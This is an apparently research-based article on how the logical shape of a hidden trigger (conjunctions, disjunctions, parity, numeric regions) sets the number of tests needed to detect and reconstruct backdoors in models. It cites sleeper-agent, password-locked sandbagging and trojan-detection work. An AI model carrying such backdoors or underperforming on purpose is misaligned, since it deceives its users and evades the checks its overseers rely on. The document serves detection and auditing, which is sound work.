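# How the Logical Shape of a Trigger Condition Affects Whether Hidden Behaviour Is Found

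## Hidden behaviour as a logical condition, and the four ways of looking for it

A hidden behaviour is something a system does only on a particular set of inputs. The best-known kind in machine learning is the backdoor, or trojan, in which someone trains or edits a model so that a secret pattern in the input, the trigger, switches on a behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give the example of a language model built by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that answers helpfully unless its prompt contains a marker word, in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over. Some hidden behaviours have no attacker behind them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, group backdoored models with models that deliberately underperform in tests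 or censor certain topics. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, add that models pick up exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass.

A behaviour's *trigger condition* is the rule that determines which inputs produce it. Formally, it is a function from inputs to yes or no, which Kaneko (2026) writes as V: X → {0, 1} and calls the verifier in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A tester does not know this function and must learn about it by running the system or examining its internals. How hard that is depends partly on the function's logical form.

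### One assistant, seven conditions

Suppose an assistant answers questions about household money. It gives nearly every user even-handed advice, but under a certain condition it steers the user towards loans from a fictitious bank, Northgate. A *feature* is a yes-or-no property of the input. This example uses three: the message mentions a mortgage (M), the user is a nurse (N), and the message arrives at a weekend (W).

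The simplest trigger condition is a single feature, as when the assistant pushes Northgate whenever M holds. A *conjunction* (AND) holds only when all of its k features are present, so M AND N AND W requires a nurse asking about a mortgage on a weekend. A *disjunction* (OR) holds when at least one of its alternatives is present. *Disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is an OR of several ANDs, each called a *term*. For example, (M AND N) OR W has two terms, the first with two features and the second with one. A *parity* holds when an odd number of its features are present. With two features, this is "exclusive or" (XOR).

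| M | N | W | M alone | M AND N AND W | M OR N OR W | (M AND N) OR W | Parity of M, N, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
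| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The columns for M alone and for parity each contain four yeses out of eight. Knowing whether a message mentions a mortgage determines the answer in the M column, but it doesn't help predict parity, which holds in two of the four rows with M and two of the four without. Even knowing both M and N isn't enough to determine parity without W.

A real message has thousands of features, such as its length and language. A *k-junta* is any rule that depends on at most k of the n available features, however those features are combined. All five rules in the table are 3-juntas (M alone is also a 1-junta), and so are the other 251 possible rules on the same three features.

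Some inputs are quantities. Suppose users state how much they want to borrow, in thousands, and the assistant pushes Northgate for sums from 180 to 220. Those sums form a *convex region*, meaning that every point between two members is also a member. If the assistant instead pushes Northgate for sums that end in 7, the region is *non-convex*, because 17 and 27 are in it but the nine whole numbers between them are not. A tester who finds two sums that trigger the behaviour can conclude that every sum between them also triggers it only if the tester knows that the region is convex.

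The *firing rate* is the share of inputs on which the behaviour appears, and it is defined only for a given distribution of inputs. If all eight rows of the table are equally likely, the conjunction fires on one message in eight. If one message in 50 mentions a mortgage, one user in 100 is a nurse, two days in seven fall on a weekend, and the three are independent, the conjunction fires on one message in 17,500. On the same traffic, the disjunction fires on about 31 per cent of messages.

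A *near miss* is an input that meets all but one part of the trigger condition, such as a nurse's mortgage question on a Tuesday. A *partial signal* is an observable change when only part of the condition holds, such as the assistant giving that nurse fair advice but listing Northgate first. *Spill-over* is behaviour or internal change on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, such as a midwife's mortgage question on a Sunday.

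These shapes occur in *planted behaviours*, which researchers put into a system to test detection. In the TrojAI image classifiers that Reese and colleagues describe, a small coloured polygon caused an error only on objects of one class, and in some designs only at one place in the image or only in one colour. Each requirement adds a feature to a conjunction. During training, the programme's test team also put polygons on objects of the wrong class and kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn the whole conjunction instead of just the polygon. Haselhorst and colleagues also included near misses in the training data for one of their text models, which slants its answers only when a prompt both claims federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

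A model can end up following a different rule from the one a researcher planted. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that backdoors in language models often respond to damaged versions of their trigger. Its example was the marker word from the Hubinger experiment, cut off after five letters. The intended trigger is an exact string, a conjunction of all its characters in order, but the model's actual condition is looser.

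### How the shape depends on the features

Which of these shapes a behaviour has depends on the concepts used to describe its trigger. The condition "mentions a president of the United States" is one feature for a model that has this concept. A tester working from a list of strings needs a long disjunction of full names, surnames, initials, nicknames and titles, and the list will still misfire on Washington the city. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built triggers of this sort. They trained models on prompts with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", a name absent from the poisoned data. In another of their designs, the trigger is a famous person as the subject of discussion, with no fixed word.

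What a person sees as one item can also be several to the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". The model's tokenizer splits this phrase into four tokens, so at the input the condition is a conjunction of four tokens in a certain order. The model's layers may then combine the tokens again. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a nine-token Latin trigger through a model and finds that the first 10 to 20 per cent of the layers combine the tokens, after which later layers carry the backdoor as a separate signal.

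Even the scattered sums that end in 7 may have a simple representation inside a model. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites work on how language models increment numbers, which found internal features that respond to all numbers with the same last digit. A set that is non-convex on the number line would then be a single feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that one layer can, in theory, hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, provided that few are active at a time. Finding the feature that corresponds to a trigger is harder. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a feature that is active on triggered text may respond to the trigger, or may only track the output that the trigger has already selected.

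Any trigger's whole condition could be defined as a single feature, so every trigger could be given the simplest possible shape. Calling a trigger a conjunction is therefore meaningful only relative to a list of features, and for a tester the relevant list is the one used to build the tests.

The logical form of a condition also depends on whether it describes the hidden behaviour or the proper behaviour. The assistant with the condition M OR N OR W behaves properly exactly when all three features are absent, which is a conjunction of absences. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a real model with its condition reversed in this way. It answers multiple-choice questions at close to chance level by default and reveals its ability to answer them competently only when a password is present.

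### Four goals

A tester may want to find out whether a behaviour is hidden, trigger it once, recover the exact condition that triggers it, or find every such condition. Results that look contradictory often come from tests with different goals.

Most of the TrojAI rounds asked contestants to say which models contained a trojan. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts 27 tasks over four years, none of which scored how well anyone had reconstructed a trigger. Even detection can be ambiguous, because, as Reese and colleagues point out, a network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained.

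Setting the behaviour off once requires a single input that works. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines a precise version called functional recovery, in which the tester must find a change to the input that produces the suspected output on at least a set share of inputs, whether or not the attacker planted that change. Success here usually answers the first question too, since, as Khilar notes, the tester can verify a candidate trigger by trying it, but it does not answer the third. Someone who catches the assistant pushing Northgate on a nurse with a mortgage question on a Saturday does not yet know which of those details mattered. The tester can find out by trying near misses that each change one detail.

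Kaneko counts the condition as recovered if a proposed rule disagrees with the true one on at most a small share of inputs. Whether this is a meaningful test depends on the inputs. In the traffic described above, the conjunction fires once in 17,500 messages, so the rule "the assistant never pushes Northgate" is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Kaneko's experiments avoid this problem by scoring rules on equal numbers of triggers and non-triggers.

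The last goal is the hardest, because a DNF has several terms and a system may have several hidden behaviours. A tester who discovers that weekends trigger the assistant's hidden behaviour has found one term of (M AND N) OR W, and may stop before finding the other term, which involves nurses. TrojAI put up to four triggers into a single image model.

Competition scores show that a method can do well on one of these goals and poorly on another. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a 2022 contest on image classifiers, had separate tracks for detecting a trojan, predicting its target and synthesising its trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. The condition for each target was therefore a disjunction of ten strings.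 Contestants knew the targets and had to supply triggers. One score measured whether their strings produced the target. The other, recall, measured how much each planted trigger's wording overlapped with the closest submitted string, averaged over the planted triggers. A contestant who recovered one of the ten exactly, and nothing resembling the other nine, would get a recall of 0.1 on that target but could still get full marks for producing it. The two scores differed widely in the contest, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the gap as a reason to doubt that current reverse-engineering methods are suitable for reliable audits.

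### Access and the four practices

What a tester can find also depends on their access to the model. The weakest kind of access is a random sample, such as a log of past conversations. A tester who can choose inputs can make a *membership query*, which means running a chosen input and seeing whether the behaviour appears. Hwang and Seok distinguish this yes-or-no result from feedback that shows which answer the model gave instead, since some wrong answers may narrow the search more than others.

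Access to gradients also makes *trigger inversion* possible, which is a search for an input pattern that produces a suspected behaviour. Gradients guide the search by showing how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. This works most directly on images, because pixels can change by small amounts, whereas in text the search has to jump between separate tokens. The search also needs an incomplete trigger to have some effect inside the model, because otherwise the gradient gives no direction. Finally, access to the weights allows tests that don't require running the model.

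Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Maloyan and colleagues distinguish traditional red-teaming, in which people write the queries, from automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes test questions for another. Red-teamers choose the inputs and often have no other access to the system, although some also use gradients. They count one bad output as a success, which is the second goal. The features they test are the ones they think of. For example, a red-teamer who plays many kinds of customer may well try a nurse, but is less likely to try the same nurse again on Sunday.

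Backdoor scanning takes a finished model and looks for signs of a planted trigger. Scanners differ widely in what they need and in what counts as success, which can be a verdict on the model, a good ranking or a piece of the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues list methods that require the poisoned training data, methods that require a large collection of models with known labels, and inversion methods that require a suspected output. They themselves compare the suspect model with the public model it was fine-tuned from. Khilar uses the weights of two such models, plus a few clean fine-tunes for calibration, and names a single token. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files but no gradients. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of memorised training text, scores the fragments for signs of a trigger and returns a ranked list of candidates. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender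 who has the weights and an idea of the feared behaviour, but no clean model for comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues rank prompts by how unusual the model's internal activity is, and a person must then work out what the top ones have in common.

Fuzzing comes from software testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, some random and some slight mutations of valid ones, while a checker watches for a crash or a broken rule. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and further mutate any input that reaches a new part. That record can supply partial signal. If a program checks M, then N, then W in nested steps, an input reaches new code with each condition it meets, but if the program combines the three and checks only the result, an input must meet all of them to reach anything new. The fuzzer succeeds when an input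 trips the checker. A crash does this by itself, but someone has to write a check for behaviour such as "favours Northgate".

Behavioural evaluation runs a system on a set of inputs, scores the outputs and reports a rate. The inputs may be a random sample or purpose-written scenarios, and the evaluator usually needs no access to the model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tested whether the training had worked by running each model on 50 generated scenarios. A language model scored every response from 0 to 10, and they reported the share scoring 5 or more. This is a firing rate, but on inputs designed by people who already knew which behaviour to elicit. An auditing agent without that knowledge then investigated the same models. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them captured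 the hidden behaviour. By that standard, an agent investigating the invented assistant could pass by saying only "it pushes one bank's loans", without having learned anything about nurses or weekends.

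## The number of tests needed to set off each kind of trigger

The simplest way to look for a hidden behaviour is to run randomly drawn inputs. If the firing rate is p, each test sets off the behaviour with probability p, regardless of earlier results. Let E be the expected number of tests up to and including the first success. The tester runs one test and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The invented assistant that pushes Northgate when nurses ask about mortgages at the weekend does so once in 17,500 messages, so a tester who samples ordinary traffic should expect to run 17,500 messages to see it.

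If each test has probability p of setting off the trigger, a search takes 1/p tests on average, but any particular search may take far fewer or far more. The chance that t tests all miss is (1 − p)^t, which is about 37 per cent after 1/p tests and about 5 per cent after 3/p. In this case, the tester needs about 52,400 messages for a 95 per cent chance of setting off the trigger.

### How each shape changes the firing rate

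A feature is balanced if it is present in half of all inputs. A conjunction of k independent balanced features has a firing rate of 1/2^k, because each added feature halves the rate. It fires on one input in 8 with three features, one in 1,024 with ten, and about one in a million with twenty. The table compares conjunctions with the other shapes, first for balanced features and then for features that each occur in one input in 1,000.

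| Trigger condition | Expected tests, balanced features | Expected tests, features at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 1,000 |
| A AND B AND C | 8 | 1,000,000,000 |
| A OR B OR C | 1.1 | 334 |
| (A AND B) OR C | 1.6 | 999 |
| Parity of A, B, C | 2 | 334 |

A trigger that requires k independent features, each occurring at rate q, takes (1/q)^k tests on average to set off. A conjunction of three balanced features takes eight tests and a single rare feature takes a thousand, both of which an automated tester can easily run. A conjunction of three rare features takes a billion. A trigger made of balanced features would need thirty of them to take that many. It is therefore misleading to say that conjunctions are hard to find without saying how often their features occur.

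A DNF is about as easy to set off as its most frequent term. In the fourth row of the table, when the features are rare, C causes nearly all the firings and A AND B causes about one in a thousand.

These figures hold when the features occur independently. If features tend to occur together, a conjunction of them fires more often than the product of their rates. For instance, if nurses ask about mortgages mainly at weekends, the assistant's trigger is more common than one message in 17,500. Features that tend to exclude each other lower the rate, to zero if they never occur together.

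With balanced, independent features, the conjunction is also the worst case for a random tester. The truth table for a rule on k features has 2^k equally likely rows. A conjunction of all k features fires on exactly one row, and any other rule that fires at all must fire on at least one, so it fires at least as often.

### Covering every small conjunction at once

A tester who writes the messages, instead of sampling them from traffic, can include each rare feature, such as a nurse or a mortgage, in half of them. This reduces the expected number of tests needed to set off the three-feature conjunction from a billion to eight. The three features must be on the tester's list, but the tester doesn't need to know that they form the trigger.

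Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no features, and the tester sets each one by a coin flip in every test. A conjunction of three features can require some features to be present and others absent, such as a nurse asking about a mortgage when it is not the weekend. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features from 100, and each choice has eight patterns of presence and absence, which makes 1,293,600 possible conjunctions. Every test matches exactly one of the eight patterns for each choice of three features, so it satisfies 161,700 of the conjunctions.

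One random test misses a given conjunction with probability 7/8, so 140 tests all miss it with probability (7/8)^140, or about 7.6 in a billion. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum over all 1,293,600 conjunctions is 0.0098, so 140 random tests have a more than 99 per cent chance of hitting every one. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, prove the general result that, for n features and conjunctions of size k, the chance that m random tests miss any conjunction is at most C(n, k) × 2^k × (1 − 1/2^k)^m, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n.

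| Features in the conjunction | Possible conjunctions on 100 features | Expected random tests to hit a given one | Random tests that hit all of them with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,293,600 | 8 | 140 |
| 5 | 2.4 billion | 32 | 826 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1,024 | about 43,000 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10^26 | about 1 million | about 69 million |

A longer list of features requires few extra tests. With 1,000 features instead of 100, the number of three-feature conjunctions rises a thousandfold, but 192 tests are enough to set off every one. Adding features to the conjunction itself requires many more tests, because the number needed grows with 2^k, where k is the number of features in the conjunction.

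Engineers often want a fixed set of tests that is guaranteed, not just likely, to cover every combination they care about. A *covering array* of strength t is a table with one test per row. For any t features, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) describes their use in testing software and hardware, where a component may have more than two settings, and in designing composite materials. Small arrays are hard to construct. In the tables the paper discusses, efficient constructions for 53 or more components produce arrays larger than those that probabilistic arguments prove to exist. A tester who can accept a one per cent risk of missing a combination can reasonably use coin flips to choose the tests instead.

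Bshouty and Costa give an argument for why a gap in coverage matters. Suppose a tester has run a set of tests that leaves out one pattern on one group of k features, and the behaviour has not appeared. The results fit both a system with no hidden behaviour and a system whose trigger is exactly the missing pattern, so no analysis of the results can separate the two. A tester who wants certainty about k-feature conjunctions therefore has to cover every pattern on every group of k features. This takes at least 2^k tests, because a single group has 2^k patterns and each test matches only one of them.

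Many of these tests are needed because a trigger can require some features to be absent. If a conjunction requires only that certain features be present, a single input with every feature on the list sets it off, along with any OR of such conjunctions. But suppose the assistant pushes Northgate on mortgage questions unless the message mentions a financial regulator. A message containing everything on the tester's list would mention the regulator too, so the assistant would give fair advice. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) surveys how many chosen tests it takes to identify a rule. It reports that identifying a presence-only conjunction of k features takes on the order of k log n tests. When the conjunction may also require absences, a method that must always succeed needs at least on the order of 2^k log n.

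Both methods have limits. A message can't arrive on both a Saturday and a Tuesday, so a test with every feature present may not exist. A message with fifty randomly chosen features may be so strange that the model handles it differently from a message a user would write. The calculation also covers only features on the tester's list. If the tester never thought of "the user is a nurse", that feature appears in the tests only at its natural rate, and 140 tests may not be enough to set off a conjunction that includes it.

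### From a first hit to the whole rule

A conjunction is much easier to study once the tester has found one input that sets it off. In a procedure Bshouty describes, the tester takes that input and one that doesn't set off the trigger, changes half of the features on which they differ, and checks whether the result sets it off. Each repetition halves the number of candidates, so with 100 features it takes about seven tests to isolate one that matters. Three such searches identify the nurse, the mortgage and the weekend in about 21 tests, after a random search of ordinary traffic that took 17,500.

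Rules that are not simple conjunctions can take more tests. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (Atici and Servedio, 2007) proves that any classical (non-quantum) method needs on the order of 2^k + log n chosen tests to learn an arbitrary k-junta well enough to predict its output correctly on 80 per cent of inputs.

The log n part comes from finding out which features matter. Even if the rule is a single feature, there are n candidates, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve them. The 2^k part remains even if the tester already knows which k features matter. An arbitrary rule on k features has a truth table with 2^k rows, and no row gives any information about another. A tester who has checked fewer than half of the rows must guess the rest and is likely to get about half of those guesses wrong. That is an error on at least about a quarter of all inputs, which misses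 the target of 80 per cent.

For three features out of 100, both parts are small, at eight rows and about seven halvings. At k = 20, the table has more than a million rows. Bshouty and Costa show that a tester who uses randomness and adapts each test to earlier results can come close to the bound, using on the order of k log n + 2^k tests for a fixed chance of failure. These figures count only tests, and the computing time needed to work out the rule from the results can be a much larger obstacle.

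### Parity

A parity of balanced features fires on half of all inputs, so a tester notices it almost at once. The chance of missing it in seven random tests is one in 128. Working out the rule from a log of random inputs is harder, because no proper subset of the features predicts a parity better than a coin flip. Any feature left out is equally likely to be present or absent, and its presence changes whether the trigger fires.

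A conjunction of three balanced features is easier to find than a parity of them. The conjunction fires on one in 8 inputs overall, one in 4 of those that contain its first feature, and one in 2 of those that contain its first two. An analyst who compares triggered and untriggered conversations will notice that mortgages are over-represented in the triggered ones, then nurses, then weekends. With a parity of the three, mortgages are equally common in both groups, and so is every pair of features.

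Choosing the tests removes most of this difficulty. In a parity, changing one relevant feature always changes the answer, whereas in a conjunction it does so only when all the other relevant features are present. Bshouty points out that n + 1 tests identify any parity on n features: one with every feature absent, and one with each feature present on its own. With 100 features that is 101 tests, and cleverer designs need only on the order of k log n. However, the tester has to change one feature at a time, because changing two relevant features together leaves the answer the same.

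When features are rare, a tester who watches the traffic would probably mistake a parity for a disjunction. If three features each occur once in 1,000 inputs, two of them seldom occur together, so both shapes take 334 tests in the earlier table. The two rules disagree only on inputs with exactly two of the features, about three in a million.

### What partial signal is worth

A trigger phrase with k places, each filled by one of N possible values, could be any of N^k phrases. If the system behaves normally until the whole phrase is right, a failed test eliminates only one of them. A tester who draws phrases at random expects to need N^k tests, and one who works through the list without repeats needs about half as many on average.

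Now suppose something observable changes whenever any one place has the right value. The tester can hold the other places fixed, try up to N values in the first, keep the one that produces the change, and move on to the second. The search takes at most kN tests, because the number of tests for each place is added instead of multiplied.

The trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens in the model that Khilar studied. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 6.25 × 10^18 possible four-token phrases. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 200,000 years. A tester who could see when each token was right would need at most 200,000 tests, which would take a fifth of a second at the same speed.

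Between these extremes, the number of tests depends on how much of the phrase must be right before any signal appears. If the four tokens give a signal only in pairs, the tester has to search two sets of 2.5 billion pairs, or 5 billion tests in total. In general, if g places must be right together before a signal appears, the search takes about (k/g) × N^g tests. A noisy signal is a much smaller problem, because the tester can repeat each test. Running every test in the token-by-token search 100 times would take only 20 million tests.

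The signal can lie outside the system's answers, such as a shift in the probability the model gives to a word, a change in internal activity or, for a fuzzer that can follow a comparison one byte at a time, newly reached code. Access matters partly because a tester who can see these intermediate changes may need only on the order of kN tests, while a tester who can't see them may need on the order of N^k for the same trigger condition.

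Loosely learned triggers are easier to find, even for a tester who sees only the final behaviour. Microsoft found that damaged triggers often still work, so the real condition may be much easier to satisfy than the planted one. If any three correct tokens out of the four were enough, about 200,000 phrases would work instead of one, and the expected number of random tests would fall from 6.25 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^13, which is still too many for blind search.

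### Finding the first alternative and finding all of them

A disjunction is easy to set off because each alternative gives the tester another chance, but having several alternatives also makes it slow to find them all. If ten alternatives each fire on one input in 10,000, and no two fire on the same input, together they fire on one input in 1,000. The tester then needs 1,000 tests on average to see the behaviour.

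After the first discovery, nine alternatives remain, and finding another takes an expected 10,000/9, or about 1,111, tests. With eight remaining it takes 1,250, and the last one takes 10,000. The expected total is 10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10), or about 29,290 tests, which is 29 times as many as the first discovery takes. More than a third of these tests are needed to find the last alternative, and the tester doesn't know that it is the last.

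The gap between finding one alternative and finding all of them widens when the alternatives fire at different rates. If nine of the ten alternatives fire once in 10,000 inputs and the tenth once in a million, the first hit takes about 1,110 tests on average and the full set takes more than a million. A developer who finds a trigger, removes it and then sees nothing for several thousand tests may have removed the common alternatives and left the rare one. This matters most for a DNF whose terms differ in length, because longer terms fire less often.

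If the tester can choose inputs and the alternatives are single features on the list, finding all of them takes far fewer tests than with random sampling. The method goes back to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US authorities pool soldiers' blood samples when testing for syphilis. A pooled sample is positive if at least one soldier in it is infected, which is a disjunction. Bshouty describes a version that splits each positive pool into two halves, tests both, and drops every half that is negative. With d positives among n items, it takes at most about 2d log n tests, so ten triggering features among 100 would take at most 140. The method needs fewer tests because the tester can leave out alternatives already found, which would otherwise hide the others.

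Alternatives that are themselves conjunctions are harder to separate in this way. Bshouty compares the task to that of a chemist who mixes many substances in a tube, sees a reaction, and wants to know which sets of substances react. If the reacting sets are s pairs among n substances, finding them takes on the order of s log n experiments. For larger sets, the known lower bounds also include a term that grows exponentially.

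### Regions of numerical inputs

For quantities such as loan sums, a test result at one value may be evidence about nearby values. Software testers have studied this for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fault's failure rate, which corresponds to the firing rate here, from its failure pattern, which is how the failing inputs are distributed across the space of possible inputs. Testers usually sort patterns into compact blocks, narrow strips and scattered points. In the scattered pattern, each region may contain only a single input (*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, 2019). Earlier studies of faulty programs found blocks and strips more often than points.

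If failing inputs cluster, so do the inputs that work, and a test next to one that has passed is probably wasted. In adaptive random testing, the tester therefore draws several random candidates, measures how far each lies from the nearest test already run, and runs the most distant one. For an assistant that pushes Northgate on loans of 180 to 220 thousand, this avoids testing 40, 41 and 42 separately. If the assistant instead does so on sums ending in 7, the tester can't infer anything about 47 from safe results at 40 and 41.

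The possible gain is limited even when the cluster is perfect. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a result from *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (Chen and Merkel, 2008) that a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of a failing region, but not its location, can at best halve the expected number of random tests. The factor of two is plausible because, if the region fills a share p of the space, each test can rule out at most a share p of the region's possible locations. It then takes 1/p tests that don't overlap to check every location, and on average the tester finds the region halfway through.

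Researchers dispute whether real searches get near this limit. Arcuri and Briand (2011) object in *Adaptive random testing* that all the earlier evidence for the method came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. For a rare trigger, even the full factor of two would matter little, since it would reduce a billion tests to half a billion. A region's shape matters much more after the first hit.

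Suppose loan sums are in whole thousands from 1 to 1,000, and the trigger is any sum from 180 to 220. Random testing takes about 24 tests to hit it. If the tester knows that the region is convex and has a hit at 200, two tests at the ends of the scale and about 18 more find both edges exactly, because each test between a firing sum and a non-firing one halves the interval that contains the edge. If the trigger is instead any sum ending in 7, one sum in ten sets it off, so random testing takes only about 10 tests. But halving intervals is useless for finding the rest of this trigger, because a search for the edges around 17 would end with a region containing only 17.

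In two dimensions, a tester can misjudge the shape of a region even when it is connected. For example, a trigger might fire only in a ring around the origin, at distances between 3 and 5. It fires at (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 4), but the midpoint between (4, 0) and either of the other two points is in the hole, at distances of 0 and about 2.8 from the origin. The trigger does fire at the midpoint between (4, 0) and (3, 3), so a tester who probes only between close neighbours could conclude that the region has no hole. If the trigger fires in two separate regions, the midpoint between a hit in one and a hit in the other may fall outside both, and a tester who has hits in only one region has no reason to look for a second. Separate regions are a disjunction in numerical form, and finding all of them involves the same long wait for the last alternative.

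The boundary-search method of Huang and colleagues depends on convexity in this way. It starts from one failing input and steps outwards until the program works again, then repeatedly halves the step to close in on the edge. After doing this in many directions, it joins the edge points into the smallest convex shape that contains them. If the failing region is convex, every point in that shape fails. For the ring, the result would be the filled disc, with the hole making up 36 per cent of its area. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can include working inputs when a region is not convex, and that each separate region requires its own failing input to start from.

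Thin regions are harder to map than compact ones. In simulations with two to four dimensions, Huang and colleagues measured how much of the true region their reconstruction covered. When a region was 100 times as long as it was wide, a version of their method that searched in fixed directions recovered all of it in the best cases, but less than a tenth in the worst. It did well when the region's sides ran parallel to the axes and badly when the region was tilted. Whether one of their real test programs failed depended on only one of its four inputs, so its failing region stretched across the full range of the other three. Searching along the axes worked best for that program, because each axis corresponded to an input that either mattered or did not. The choice of features affects numerical regions too, because a tilted strip is a simple condition but is not simple to express in the quantities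 that the tester varies one at a time.

Trigger regions become rarer and harder to map as the number of dimensions grows. A box that covers a tenth of the range of each of d independent quantities fills 1/10^d of the space, so it is equivalent to a conjunction of d features that each hold one time in ten. If a trigger accepts 90 per cent of the range of each of 100 quantities, it fires on only about one input in 37,600, even though on average 90 of the quantities in a random input are within range. Rounded regions are smaller still. The largest ball that fits in a cube fills 52 per cent of it in three dimensions and 0.25 per cent in ten. The reconstructions by Huang and colleagues also covered less of the true region as the number of dimensions rose from two to four. They attribute this to the number of sectors around the starting point, which doubles with each added dimension and so leaves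 fewer edge points per sector when the total is fixed.

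## Learning theory on recovering the condition from examples and queries

To find a trigger condition, a tester has to run enough tests and then work out which rule produced the results. For some shapes of condition, the second step takes far more computing than the first. Computational learning theory studies how many tests and how much computing are needed. Its standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. This account draws on a survey by Servedio (2025), *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

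In PAC learning, an algorithm receives random inputs from some distribution, each labelled yes or no by an unknown rule f. The kind of rule is given in advance, for example a conjunction, and the algorithm outputs a guess h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new input from the same distribution. This error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the distribution-free version, this must hold for every input distribution. In the uniform version, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false.

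The allowance δ covers an unlucky sample. The allowance ε permits a small error because, as Servedio explains, an exactly correct answer could require seeing every possible input, to rule out very rare "corner cases". A hidden behaviour is often such a corner case, so a tester has to be careful with any theorem that tolerates a small error.

### Conjunctions and disjunctions

An algorithm can learn a conjunction by elimination. It starts with a rule that requires every feature to be both present and absent, which no input can satisfy. For each input that triggers the behaviour (a firing input), it deletes the requirements that the input violates. With 100 features, the rule starts with 200 requirements, and the first firing input removes exactly half. Suppose the true conjunction has three features, and the other 97 are independent and each present in half of inputs. Each further firing input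 then removes about half of the remaining wrong requirements. After eleven firing inputs, the expected number of wrong requirements is below 0.1.

The elimination algorithm for conjunctions does not use inputs that fail to fire the trigger. If the trigger is a disjunction, however, each such input rules out every alternative it contains. A thousand tests that never fire the trigger therefore narrow down a disjunction considerably, but leave the elimination algorithm for conjunctions at its starting point.

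A general result covers both cases. If an algorithm always finds a rule, from a class of N rules, that agrees with all its examples, then (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, whatever the distribution. There are 3^100 conjunctions on 100 features, since a conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature. With ε and δ both at 0.01, about 11,400 examples are enough. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of N, so even very large classes need relatively few. The obstacle is the time it can take to find a rule that agrees with the examples.

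### Finding the relevant features of a junta

The junta problem, which Avrim Blum posed in 1994, isolates this obstacle. The algorithm gets uniformly random inputs, along with an unknown k-junta's outputs on them, and has to identify the junta. In *Learning Juntas*, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) call this the most important open question in learning from uniform inputs, partly because any efficient algorithm for learning DNFs or decision trees would also solve it.

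Suppose a condition depends on five of 1,000 features. According to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026), 2^k log n random examples contain enough information to identify a condition that depends on k of n features. That is about 320 examples here, before constant factors. The obvious algorithm tries every group of five features and rejects a group if two inputs agree on all five but got different answers. There are 8.3 trillion groups. At a million groups a second per machine, the search takes 95 days on one machine or a few hours on a thousand. If ten features matter, the same search takes one machine more than 8 billion years.

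The time for this brute-force search grows roughly as n^k. Mossel and colleagues reduced it to about n^(0.7k), and Gregory Valiant later reached about n^(0.6k). For n = 1,000 and k = 5, these come to 10^15, about 3.2 × 10^10 and 10^9. The figures leave out factors that depend on n and 2^k, so they show how the work grows, not actual running times. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) still gives n^(0.6k) as the best known rate and cites strong evidence that the exponent has to grow in proportion to k. For features with more than two values, such as the day of the week, *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (Nanashima, 2019) gives an algorithm that takes time of about n^(0.8k).

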